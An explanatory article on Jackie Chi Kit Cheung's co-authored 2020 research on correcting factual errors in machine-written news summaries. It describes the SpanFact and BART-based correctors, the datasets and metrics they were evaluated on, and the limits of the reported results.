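# Jackie Chi Kit Cheung's work on correcting factual errors in generated summaries

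## Why summaries were corrected after they were written

Jackie Chi Kit Cheung is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He studies programs that generate text, including automatic summarizers, according to his profile at CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that named him an AI chair in 2018. In October 2020 he co-authored two papers on correcting a generated summary so that it agrees with the text it summarizes. *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SpanFact, which blanks out the names and numbers in a summary and refills them from the original text. For *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a model to undo errors that they had inserted into good summaries.

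Students led both papers, which appeared at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. Yue Dong did most of the SpanFact work as an intern at Microsoft, where four of the six authors worked. The other paper came entirely from McGill and Mila. Its first author, Meng Cao, names Cheung as doctoral supervisor in a profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks.

### Summaries in new words

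An extractive summarization program copies sentences or phrases from the document (the "source"), while an abstractive one writes new sentences. By 2020 the leading abstractive summarizers were neural networks trained on hundreds of thousands of news articles, each paired with a human-written "reference" summary. Training adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to each word of the reference summary, based on the article and the words before it. This produces fluent text, but Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that it does not necessarily reward agreement with the article, so a sentence the network rates as probable can still be wrong.

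Meng Cao and colleagues open with the example of a CNN report from Jerusalem about Israel's Memorial Day. The report quoted Valerie Braham, whose husband had died in a terror attack in Paris that January. A summarizer turned this into a sentence about "France's memorial day commemoration". The article does mention Paris and the French prime minister, but it doesn't describe a French memorial day. Changing one word corrects the sentence.

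That summary fails on factual consistency, which means agreement with the source. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, distinguish this from fact checking, which compares a claim with everything known about the world. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is therefore consistent. A summary can also add a true fact that its source does not support. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as Conservative candidate for mayor of London, which did not give the year of the election. The human-written summary and one of the machine summaries both supplied the correct year, 2016.

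Maynez and colleagues call this kind of addition extrinsic because the content appears nowhere in the source. Intrinsic errors misuse material that is in the source. For example, another system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, when the article had mentioned him as Goldsmith's likely rival. The distinction affects whether an error can be corrected from the source. The Jerusalem article contains the word that should replace "France", but if the summary had given the wrong year for the London election, there would have been no year in the source article to replace it with.

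### How often summaries were wrong

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 articles. Its reference summaries are highlights by the articles' own writers, which run to roughly 50 words and stay close to the article's wording. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles. It uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, so a name or date that appears only in the first sentence is missing from the source. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 XSum reference summaries, 76.9% contained something the source did not support. A summarizer trained on XSum therefore learns to add unsupported information. Researchers also used Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline.

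Many papers from this period cite a figure of "about 30%" for the share of summaries that are wrong, and it has two separate sources. In *Faithful to the Original*, Ziqiang Cao (not the Cao who worked with Cheung), Wei and colleagues (2017) read 100 one-sentence summaries of Gigaword sentences and judged 27 of them false and 5 more too incomplete to judge. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) inspected 200 summaries from various abstractive systems and found consistency errors in 60.

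Dong and colleagues give a wider range, 8% to 30%. The low end comes from *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), in which crowd workers checked three systems' summaries of the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Two systems made errors in 25% and 26% of their summaries, and the third, a pointer-generator network, in 8%. That network can copy words straight from the source and rewrites less than the other two, which is probably why it did better.

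The results were much worse on XSum, where Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 73% to 79% of the machine summaries they checked. Even for the best system, over 90% of that content was also false. All of these rates come from the recurrent networks and early pre-trained models of 2017 to 2020, so they don't show how often a present-day language model errs.

### Why ROUGE misses these errors

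Developers at the time mostly compared summarizers by ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap between a summary and the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. For ROUGE-1, precision P is the number of shared words divided by the length of the summary, recall R is the same number divided by the length of the reference, and the usual score is

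F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In an example from Ziqiang Cao and colleagues, the reference summary was "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". The system's summary said that the Bosnian Muslims did the postponing, after the UN refugee agency pulled out of Bosnia. In the source, the agency pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees. The system's summary has nine words and shares four with the five-word reference, so its precision is 4/9, its recall is 4/5 and its ROUGE score is 0.57. The same type of system averaged about 0.34 on the whole test set, so this false summary scored well above average.

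ROUGE does not use the source. A wrong country lowers the overlap by one word, while an accurate paraphrase may lower it by half a dozen. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had people rate the output of 13 systems on 100 articles. For the abstractive systems, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and consistency was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.197, compared with 0.431 on the same summaries for an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Of the three systems that Falke and colleagues checked, the one with the lowest ROUGE scores made by far the fewest errors.

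One might hope that the summarizer itself has some internal sense of when a summary is wrong, since it can assign a probability to any candidate text. Cheung had tested this with his student Krtin Kumar before either corrector existed. Kumar and Cheung (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Neural Abstractive Summarizers using Contrastive Examples*, took human-written summaries and swapped words for others of the same grammatical category, either within the summary or from the source. "Passengers fall from plane over Congo" became "Passengers fall over plane from Congo". They then scored each version by adding up the log-probabilities that the summarizer gave to its words:

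score(y) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

For 70% to 89% of the sources, depending on the system, at least one altered summary scored higher than the human one.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because each source had around fifty altered versions and only one had to beat the human summary to count. In individual comparisons, the two CNN/DailyMail systems gave the human summary a higher probability than the altered one 93% and 96% of the time, while the Gigaword system did so 49% of the time. Many of the alterations were not factual errors. In a sample of 200 that had beaten the human summary on Gigaword, 49.5% had a problem of grammar or readability and 43.5% had a discrepancy of meaning. Meng Cao and colleagues later cited the result as being about inconsistent summaries, which is true of somewhat less than half of that sample. The result still shows that a summarizer's own probabilities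 were an unsafe check on its facts.

### Three places to intervene

One way to reduce errors is to change the summarizer itself. Ziqiang Cao and colleagues used tools to extract short statements of who did what from the source, then fed these to the network alongside the source. False summaries fell from 27% to 6%, and ROUGE-1 rose by three points. Dong and colleagues object that such redesigns often lower ROUGE, by an amount they put at 5 to 10 points, because the model avoids errors by leaving out informative content. Cao's result on Gigaword shows that this loss is not inevitable, at least for single sentences. A drawback that is harder to avoid is that each redesign requires building and training a new summarizer, and does not improve those already in use.

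A builder could also leave the summarizer unchanged and choose more carefully among its outputs, since most systems generate many candidate summaries before returning one. Falke and colleagues scored each candidate with an entailment model. For each summary sentence, they took the highest score that any single source sentence gave it, then averaged these scores across the summary. On a validation sample restricted to articles with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, the best entailment model cut the share of incorrect summaries from 42.1% to 28.0%. That model was not available for the final test. The model they used instead had brought only a small improvement on the validation sample, and on the test articles it raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. Better entailment models might have made ranking work, but even a perfect scorer can't select a correct summary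 unless one of the candidates is correct.

The third option was a corrector, a separate model that takes the source and a finished summary and returns an edited summary. The same corrector can work with any summarizer without retraining it. If the corrector changes only a few words, the rest of the summary keeps its content and style, and the ROUGE score hardly changes. But the corrector has to run on every summary, and it makes mistakes of its own, such as turning a correct sentence into a false one. This risk is especially important because most CNN/DailyMail summaries were correct to begin with.

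### FactCC and artificial errors

A corrector also needs examples to learn from, and in 2019 there was no large hand-labeled collection even for the easier job of detecting inconsistent summaries. Kryściński and colleagues at Salesforce therefore generated examples automatically from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. For the consistent examples, they left some sentences unchanged and paraphrased others by machine-translating them into another language and back. For the inconsistent ones, they applied rules that swapped a name for another name in the article, swapped a number or a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". They also duplicated or deleted some words so that a classifier trained on the examples would get used to clumsy machine prose. They trained this classifier, FactCC, on the resulting 1,003,355 examples, about half of which were inconsistent.

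To test FactCC on real errors, Kryściński and colleagues collected sentences from the output of ten summarization systems. They labeled the sentences themselves because the crowd workers they tried first disagreed too often. The test set has 503 sentences, 441 consistent and 62 inconsistent, though Dong and colleagues count 508, with the same 62 inconsistent ones. Always answering "consistent" would be right 88% of the time, so Kryściński and colleagues weighted the two classes equally, which makes guessing score 50%. FactCC scored 74%, while comparable classifiers trained on general entailment or fact-checking data scored about 52%. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved errors of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to write a rule for.

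Both of Cheung's papers use this test set, on which it is hard for a corrector to do well because there are seven correct sentences for every wrong one. A corrector that introduced errors into one in seven correct sentences would cancel its own benefit even if it repaired every wrong one. There are only 62 wrong sentences, so each additional repair raises the success rate by 1.6 percentage points.

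The correctors start from two general-purpose language models. SpanFact uses BERT, which represents each word based on the words on both sides of it. With a small added layer, BERT can classify a text or select a passage in it. Meng Cao and colleagues use BART, which learned to write by restoring sentences its developers had corrupted.

Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020), a group at Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame, had the same idea. They first posted *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* in March 2020. The paper presents a redesigned summarizer and a separate corrector. To train the corrector, they replaced names in reference summaries with other names of the same type from the article and had the model restore the originals. This gave them 3 million training examples for CNN/DailyMail alone. Their main example is the same memorial-day summary, which was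 written by a system called Bottom-Up. The corrector changed France to Israel and replaced Valerie Braham, whom the summary had wrongly listed among the dead, with her husband Philippe.

This corrector edited 48.3% of Bottom-Up's summaries in the test set, nearly always with three new words or fewer, and raised the average FactCC score by 1.4%, a small gain for so many edits. Falke and colleagues had found errors in about a quarter of Bottom-Up's summaries, so a good share of the edits were probably made to summaries that had no errors. Scoring with FactCC also favors the corrector somewhat, because both were trained on errors made by swapping names.

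## SpanFact: blanking out names and numbers and refilling them from the source

SpanFact treats correction as question answering. By 2020, question-answering models could take a question and a passage and find the run of words in the passage (the "span") that answers the question. Dong and colleagues replaced the question with a summary that has a gap in it, and used the source article as the passage. The answer is the name or number that belongs in the gap. In their conference talk, they said they built on these models because the models scored above 90% on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and because other researchers were already using them to detect errors in summaries.

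### Training on correct summaries

Dong and colleagues made the training examples from human-written reference summaries. They used the program spaCy to tag the entities in each summary, mainly names, places, organizations, dates and numbers. They then blanked out either one entity or all of them and recorded where the missing words appear in the source.

One of their examples begins "john lewis partnership began as a shop on london's oxford street in 1864". If "london" is blanked out, the correct answer runs from position 65 to 71 in the article, in a sentence about the company's first shop. If every entity is blanked out, the full summary has five gaps: the company's name, London, Oxford, 1864 and the number of employees, 67,100. When a name occurs several times in an article, the correct answer is the occurrence in the sentence that most resembles the summary.

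The article mentions "john lewis" and "the partnership" but never the company's full name, so the blank for that name has no answer in the source. In such cases the model learns to point to a special marker at the start of every BERT input. When SpanFact corrects a real summary and finds nothing suitable in the source, it can point to this marker to put the original word back, whether it is right or wrong.

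Unlike FactCC, SpanFact doesn't need deliberate errors in its training data, so examples are easy to produce. Dong and colleagues had about 287,000 summaries from CNN/DailyMail, 204,000 from XSum and 3.8 million from Gigaword. The drawback is that the model learns to fill gaps in text that people wrote, while in a machine-written summary the words around the gap may be wrong too. Dong and colleagues built two versions of SpanFact, one more vulnerable to this problem than the other.

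### One gap at a time

The version called QA-span works through the summary one entity at a time:

1. It replaces the entity with a gap and leaves the rest of the summary as it is.
2. BERT reads the summary and the source together and produces a vector hᵢ (a list of numbers) for each position i.
3. Two small added layers score each position as a possible start or end of the answer.
4. The best span goes into the gap, unless the model has pointed to the marker.
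5. QA-span moves on to the next entity, using the updated summary.

The start score of position i is sᵢ = max(0, wₛ · hᵢ + bₛ), where training sets the values of wₛ and bₛ. The end score eᵢ has the same form with its own values. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(start = i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

P(end = i) = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

QA-span takes the most probable start and end, provided the end comes after the start by fewer than 10 positions. The replacement can be longer or shorter than the original. For example, in a summary of a report about a storm in Sydney, Australian homes were without power "after a decade". SpanFact changed this to the article's wording, "after a 'once in a decade' storm".

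BERT's input is also limited to 512 word pieces, including both the summary and the article, but the average CNN article has 760 words and the average Daily Mail article has 653. Dong and colleagues don't explain what they did with text that didn't fit.

In one example from Gigaword, a pointer-generator network wrote the headline "12 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting", but the source sentence said police had identified "all the 12 victims including 8 killed and 4 injured". QA-span would first blank out the 12. Of the three numbers in the source that could fill the gap, only the 8 comes directly before "killed" and just ahead of "4 injured", so it should get the highest probability. With the headline now starting with "8 killed", QA-span would blank out the 4, then put it back because the words around the gap match the same phrase in the source.

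The result is "8 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting", which has the right numbers, but the source sentence doesn't mention a shooting. SpanFact can't correct that, because "shooting" is not an entity.

### All gaps at once

If the headline had been "12 killed, 8 injured", the wrong 8 would still be there when the 12 was blanked out, and it could lead QA-span to a wrong answer. The auto-regressive version of SpanFact avoids this by blanking out every entity before filling any of them, which leaves "… killed, … injured".

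It then fills the gaps from left to right. At gap t, it combines BERT's vector for the gap, hₜ, with a vector vₜ₋₁ that represents the span it has just chosen:

zₜ = W [hₜ ; vₜ₋₁]

The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end, and training sets the matrix W. The first gap has no previous span, so the model uses the vector of the start-of-input marker instead. A small two-layer network uses zₜ to produce start and end probabilities over the source, much as in QA-span. The average of the BERT vectors inside the chosen span becomes vₜ, which feeds into the next gap. An early mistake could lead to later ones, so the model uses beam search, keeping the five most probable sequences of answers along the way and picking the best at the end.

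Dong and colleagues argue that QA-span should do better when a summary has few errors, because the correct entities around the gap are useful clues. With many errors, those clues become misleading, so removing them all is safer.

Later work on error detection supports the concern about misleading clues. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, studied programs that check each phrase of a summary by generating a question about it. When a summary was wrong, the questions often repeated its errors. One program did this in 45% of its questions about wrong CNN/DailyMail summaries and 99% of those about wrong XSum summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, it recognized 93% of correct phrases when the question had no such errors, but only 65% when the question repeated something that was not in the source.

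Shorter questions repeated fewer errors, but they could be too vague to answer. The auto-regressive version probably has a similar weakness, because a summary with all its names and numbers removed may fit several parts of an article.

### Automatic scores

Dong and colleagues ran both versions on the output of several summarizers. They measured consistency with FactCC and with their own re-implementation of a score from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020). One model generates questions about the summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over the questions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a rugby summary credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. When the question is who scored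 their first try of the season, the model answers "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, which lowers the score.

The table gives results for one summarizer on each dataset. Split Encoders is an older corrector that also starts from a summary with gaps, but it rewrites the whole text word by word.

| Summarizer (dataset) | Corrector | Question-answering score | FactCC | ROUGE-1 |
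|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up (CNN/DailyMail) | none | 70.58 | 73.66 | 41.24 |
| | Split Encoders | 70.22 | 73.15 | 39.78 |
| | QA-span | 74.15 | 76.60 | 41.13 |
| | auto-regressive | 72.78 | 74.42 | 41.04 |
| BertSumAbs (XSum) | none | 12.78 | 23.60 | 37.78 |
| | Split Encoders | 24.65 | 24.19 | 34.22 |
| | QA-span | 23.85 | 23.90 | 36.44 |
| | auto-regressive | 24.14 | 25.08 | 36.24 |
| GenParse base (Gigaword) | none | 52.63 | 46.07 | 35.23 |
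| | Split Encoders | 63.60 | 48.22 | 34.32 |
| | QA-span | 66.47 | 52.17 | 34.38 |
| | auto-regressive | 64.77 | 48.95 | 33.97 |

On CNN/DailyMail, QA-span raised both consistency scores for all four summarizers that Dong and colleagues tried, and never lowered ROUGE-1 by more than 0.14 points. Split Encoders lowered all three scores for each summarizer. Leaving the words outside the gaps unchanged seems to have been an advantage.

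As expected, QA-span had higher consistency scores on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries contain few errors, and the auto-regressive version had higher scores on XSum, where they contain many. On Gigaword, QA-span did better with two summarizers, while the auto-regressive version did better with the third, whose original output had the lowest scores. Most of these differences are only a point or two.

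The gains on the question-answering score are harder to interpret. SpanFact starts from a BERT model trained on SQuAD, and the model that answers the questions was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes unanswerable questions. Models with such similar training are likely to pick the same span for the same gap, even when it is wrong, so a higher score could partly reflect this agreement.

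But this overlap can't be the main reason the score nearly doubled on XSum while FactCC rose by two points at most. Split Encoders raised the score about as much there without starting from a question-answering model. A more likely reason is that all three correctors can copy their replacements from the source. If a summary contains a name that is missing from the source, the answer from the source can't match it. Replacing it with any name from the source makes a match possible, even if that name is wrong.

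The score is also less trustworthy on XSum, so I would not read much into its doubling. Wang and colleagues found that its correlation with human judgments was 0.55 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.17 on XSum. They measured the XSum correlation after putting the missing first sentence back into each article, because without it neither people nor the score could detect which facts were wrong.

The CNN/DailyMail gains are better evidence because Split Encoders made no gains there and FactCC scores also rose, though FactCC somewhat favors correctors that swap names. Later research gives reason for caution about question-answering scores. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that QuestEval scores did not meaningfully improve after people corrected inconsistent summaries with minimal edits. QuestEval is newer than the score Dong and colleagues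 used, but it is the same type. If such a score can fail to reflect real corrections, human judgments are needed to confirm what it measures.

### Human judgments

Dong and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to compare CNN/DailyMail summaries in pairs. They used nine sets of 50 pairs, covering three summarizers. For each pair, three workers judged which summary agreed better with the source, with no labels showing which one had been corrected.

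For Bottom-Up, raters judged the QA-span version better than the original in 34% of cases, worse in 12% and the same in 54%. The margin was narrower for BertSumAbs, at 28.6% better and 18.7% worse. For a third summarizer, TransformerAbs, the published figures are 38% better, 11.3% worse and 40.7% the same. These add up to only 90%, so at least one must be a misprint. In direct comparisons, neither QA-span nor the auto-regressive version was consistently ahead.

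The 34% is surprisingly high, given that Falke and colleagues had found errors in only about a quarter of Bottom-Up's summaries. The two groups used different samples, and some of the votes are probably noise, since Kryściński and colleagues found that crowd workers disagreed with one another. But random votes should split about equally, so they don't explain why nearly three times as many favored the correction as the original.

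Dong and colleagues also ran both versions of SpanFact on the FactCC test set and inspected the output themselves. By their count, 62 of the sentences were wrong before correction and 446 were correct. QA-span fixed 18 of the wrong sentences and introduced errors into 3 of the correct ones, raising the share of correct sentences from 87.8% to 90.7%. The auto-regressive version fixed 16 and introduced errors into 4.

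The low rate of damage is more impressive than the repair rate, since most of the sentences were already correct. It slightly understates the damage, because Dong and colleagues did not count cases where SpanFact shortened a full name to a surname or where a tagging error made the sentence less fluent. The repair rate is also uncertain, because 18 repairs out of 62 wrong sentences are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 19% to 41%. The difference between 18 and 16 repairs is too small to rank the two versions. Other researchers could not easily repeat the test because, according to *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), SpanFact had no public code.

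### What SpanFact cannot correct

SpanFact changes only the words that spaCy tags as entities. Replacing an entity can repair a confused sentence. One summary said a gray whale swam nearly 14,000 miles "from oregon state university", whose scientists had helped to track it, and SpanFact changed the starting point to Russia's Sakhalin Island. But it can't change a verb or a pronoun, or add a missing "not". Another summary accused a Muslim school of "refusing to wear headscarves". SpanFact correctly changed "muslim" to "catholic", but the summary still accused the school of refusing to wear headscarves.

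Kamoi and colleagues found that about 26% of the wrong words in the summaries they studied were outside both names and noun phrases. SpanFact misses a larger share of errors than that, because it also ignores ordinary nouns such as "shooting". Dong and colleagues planned to extend the method to noun phrases, verbs and clauses.

The other limit is that the right answer has to be in the source. To measure how often this is a problem, Cheung and his students later checked 2,838 entities in 800 XSum summaries written by a BART model (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*). The source supported 1,921 of them. Only 55 misused something from the source, such as a number that belonged to a different event. Another 421 were neither in the source nor confirmed by outside information. SpanFact can repair some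 of these, as it did with the Catholic school, but only if the source contains the right replacement.

The remaining 441 entities were true but not in the source. One summary, for instance, gave Jean-Claude Juncker's first name and his title, president of the European Commission, when the article had only "Mr Juncker". If SpanFact replaces such a detail with something from the source, the reader may lose useful information.

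Yue Dong returned to this problem during an internship at Google. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) found that 60% to 79% of the entities in XSum's reference summaries did not appear in the source, depending on the type of entity. They still blanked out entities, but filled the gaps with a model that could also draw on Wikidata, a public database of facts. One summary placed a fire in Oxfordshire, but the article mentioned only the village of Wimblington. Wikidata lists Wimblington as being in Cambridgeshire, and the model corrected the county. Across XSum, the share of entities that matched the reference summary rose from 66.3% to 70.6%. On a set of CNN/DailyMail articles chosen because their reference summaries named a place missing from the source, the share fell from 66.9% to 66.7%.

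## Cao et al.: training a model to undo deliberate errors

Meng Cao and colleagues built a corrector that takes the source and the finished summary as input and generates the whole summary again. In principle it can change, drop or add any word, whereas SpanFact only replaces names and numbers and so can't correct a verb. The changes the corrector makes in practice depend on its training, which required pairs of incorrect and correct summaries. Cao and colleagues created the errors themselves, using rules adapted from FactCC.

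### Damaging good summaries

The procedure starts with a reference summary s and its source d. With probability α = 0.3, a program damages s at random in one of four ways to produce a wrong summary s′. Otherwise, s′ = s. The corrector trains on the triple (s′, s, d), learning to produce s from s′ and d.

To create three of the four kinds of error, the program uses spaCy to find names, numbers and dates, then swaps one in the summary for another of the same type from the source. For the fourth, it swaps a pronoun for another of the same grammatical case, such as "he" for "she".

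One training example comes from a CNN report about a stomach illness on the cruise ship Celebrity Infinity. The reference summary says that "100 passengers and crew members" fell ill. The article also says that 95 of the ship's 2,117 passengers had symptoms, and the program replaced 100 with 95 in the summary. To undo this, the corrector has to learn that 95 counts only passengers, while the summary is about passengers and crew. Checking whether the number occurs in the article isn't enough, because both numbers do.

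Cao and colleagues introduced errors into 85,583 of the 287,227 training summaries in CNN/DailyMail. Of these errors, 35,113 were in names, 20,204 in pronouns, 16,858 in dates and 13,408 in numbers.

To train FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues damaged sentences from the articles, whereas Cao and colleagues damaged summaries, which are closer to what a corrector has to work on. FactCC's rules also treated people, places and organizations as one group, so they could turn "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a model can recognize as wrong without reading the article. Cao and colleagues replaced people with other people, which is harder to spot.

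Cao and colleagues left out FactCC's rule for adding or removing a "not". They chose their four kinds of error because these were the most common in 100 machine-written summaries they read from the FactCC dataset. This evidence is thin, because the sample would have contained about a dozen wrong summaries if errors were as frequent there as in the FactCC test set.

### Why most summaries stay undamaged

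A corrector trained only on damaged summaries would learn to always change something. Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained a later corrector for *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) and left 20% of the training summaries intact so that it would learn not to change correct ones. Lee, Park and colleagues left half of theirs intact in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) because many real summaries are consistent.

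Meng Cao and colleagues put errors in 30% of the training summaries and left the rest intact. They took the 30% rate from Ziqiang Cao's work on Gigaword, not from CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail reference summaries average about three sentences, and the program damages only one item in each summary it changes, so about 10% of the training sentences contain an error. This is close to the FactCC test set, where 12% of sentences are wrong.

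### Restoring them with BART

The corrector receives s′ and d as one text with a separator between them. Training adjusts it to maximize the probability of the original summary, P(s | s′, d). Since the model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, the logarithm of this probability is a sum over the words of s:

log P(s | s′, d) = Σₜ log P(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, s′, d)

Nearly all the words of s′ are already right, so the model can do well on most terms in this sum by copying. In the cruise-ship example, the first term matters most, because there the model has to write "100" although its input contains "95".

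Cao and colleagues started from BART because its original training, restoring damaged text, was similar to their task of correcting errors. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried several kinds of damage in *BART*. In text infilling, a single mask symbol replaces a usually short run of words, and the model has to predict both how many words are missing and what they are. In token deletion, words are removed without a mask, so the model also has to find where they are missing. Lewis and colleagues trained their large model with text infilling, masking 30% of the text, and also shuffled the sentences.

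BART therefore starts out able to read a faulty text and write a clean one. To correct a summary, it must also learn to find errors that no mask symbol marks, such as a wrong name, and to replace them with words that agree with a second document as well as the surrounding text. The phrase "95 passengers and crew members", for example, is good English whether or not it matches the source. The model has to learn both skills from the 287,227 summaries, on which Cao and colleagues trained it for ten passes. This took about 12 hours on four graphics processors.

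### Artificial errors and real ones

Cao and colleagues first tested the corrector on new summaries damaged by the same rules and on a similar number of undamaged ones. They counted a damaged summary as corrected only if the output matched the reference summary exactly. They then ran the corrector on the FactCC test set, which has real errors but no reference corrections, so they checked the outputs against the articles by hand.

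| | Artificial test set | FactCC test set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong texts | 5,780 | 62 |
| … that the corrector edited | 95% | 19 (30.6%) |
| … that it corrected | 62.13% | 11 (17.74%) |
| Correct texts | 5,710 | 441 |
| … that it edited | 26.27% | 39 (8.8%) |
| … that it made wrong | not reported | 5 (1.13%) |

The repair rate fell from 62% to 18%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, whose swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns do not represent the variety of errors that summarizers make. Balachandran and colleagues later came to the same conclusion about errors generated by rules.

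The corrector did worse on real errors than on artificial ones mostly because it left so many of them unedited. It edited 95% of the artificial errors but left 43 of the 62 real ones unchanged. When it did edit an incorrect text, its success rates were similar, at 65% for artificial errors and 58% for real ones. This comparison is only rough, because the two tests used different standards of success and the second percentage is based on 19 sentences.

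Kryściński and colleagues give examples of real errors that help to explain this. One summarizer wrote that "Angela Moore was back home resting", when Moore was the publicist who had said this about the guitarist B.B. King. A swap produces this kind of error. Another summary reads "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days can not be extradited". Parler is the man's mother, who could not yet be extradited to face charges over leaving him there. The summarizer merged two people into one, and no single swap in a good summary would create that sentence.

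Across the full FactCC test set, the corrector raised correct sentences from 441 to 447, or from 87.7% to 88.9%. Dong and colleagues reported that SpanFact repaired 18 sentences and spoiled 3 on the same test set. SpanFact's result looks clearly better, although the corrector's 11 repairs out of 62 are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 29%, which overlaps with SpanFact's range. Both teams judged their own system's output.

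Cao and colleagues write that of the 19 wrong sentences the model edited, 11 became correct and 7 remained wrong, which adds up to only 18. The 7 should probably be 8, which would match the 51 sentences their table lists as still wrong at the end.

The corrector altered 26.27% of the human-written summaries into which the program had inserted no errors. On the FactCC test set it altered only 8.8% of correct texts, but those are single sentences, which offer fewer chances for an edit than a whole summary. Cao and colleagues did not report how many of the altered human-written summaries became false.

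### What the edits look like

Most of the successful repairs replace a single name. One summary said that Iran was alienating "some of our closest allies", and the corrector changed Iran to America, as in the article. In a report on the Boston Marathon bombing, a summarizer confused Steve Woolfenden with his son and wrote that "Steve woolfenden, 3, was conscious but bleeding". The corrector changed the name to Leo Woolfenden. The passage that Cao and colleagues quote calls the boy only "Leo", so the corrector seems to have combined his first name with the surname. SpanFact, which copies a run of words from the source, could have produced the full name only if it appeared elsewhere in the article.

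In another case, one swap was not enough. An attack by al-Shabaab militants had killed 147 people, including 142 students, and injured 104, 19 of them critically. The summary said "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition." The corrector changed this to "19 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition." The number in critical condition is now right, but 19 people cannot include 142 students. Cao and colleagues note that the corrector would also have had to remove the phrase about the students, which is a larger change than swapping a number.

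This failure is unsurprising given the training data, in which every damaged summary differs from the original by one swapped item. The corrector is free to rewrite anything, but that freedom is of little use when no training example requires it to delete a phrase or correct a verb. The simplest repair here would have been to change "are in critical condition" to "died".

The same freedom can also introduce errors. One summary of a report about executions in Oklahoma correctly said that nitrogen "causes a quick loss of consciousness and then death from lack of oxygen". The corrector replaced "Nitrogen" with "Netherlands", perhaps because it mistook the capitalized first word for a name. In a Formula 1 report, it changed the winner of the Malaysian Grand Prix from Sebastian Vettel, who had won it, to Nico Rosberg. Where another summary said that a "Seuss book" had caused nostalgia on Twitter,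 it replaced the author's name with the title of a different Dr. Seuss book. All three errors read smoothly, and a reader without the article would notice only the first.

Of the 39 correct sentences that the corrector changed, 34 kept their meaning. In several of the published examples, it added a first name or a title, changing "Slager" to "Michael Slager" and "Obama" to "President Obama". The swapping rule is a likely cause. An article often contains both "Slager" and "Michael Slager", and if the program counts these as two different names, it can "damage" a summary by replacing the full name with the surname. The corrector would then learn to treat a bare surname as an error.

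### Using the corrector to detect errors

Cao and colleagues also used the corrector to detect errors. They counted a sentence as inconsistent if the corrector changed it and as consistent otherwise. They reported 83.10% accuracy on the FactCC test set, compared with 74.15% for the FactCC model. In the introduction, they called their model "better and more reliable" than FactCC for evaluating summaries.

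But the two percentages measure different things, because the one that Kryściński and colleagues gave for FactCC is class-balanced:

plain accuracy = (wrong sentences flagged + correct sentences passed) / 503

balanced accuracy = ½ × (wrong sentences flagged / 62 + correct sentences passed / 441)

A program that never edits anything would score 87.7% (441/503) on plain accuracy, higher than the corrector's 83.10%, but only 50% on balanced accuracy.

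In the published edits, the corrector flagged 19 of the 62 wrong sentences and passed 402 of the 441 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore ½ × (30.6% + 91.2%) = 60.9%, well below FactCC's 74.15%. The same counts give a plain accuracy of 421/503, or 83.7%. This differs from the published 83.10% by three sentences, possibly because of a misprint.

A similar mix-up affects the second measure in the comparison, F1, which combines precision and recall as in ROUGE. For the inconsistent class, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are actually wrong (19 of 58), and recall is the share of wrong sentences that are flagged (19 of 62). The corrector's F1 is 0.32 on this class and 0.91 on the consistent class, where it scores higher because most sentences are correct and it leaves most of those unchanged. Cao and colleagues published the average of the two, called macro F1, which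 is 0.612. Next to it they put 0.5106 for FactCC, also as macro F1.

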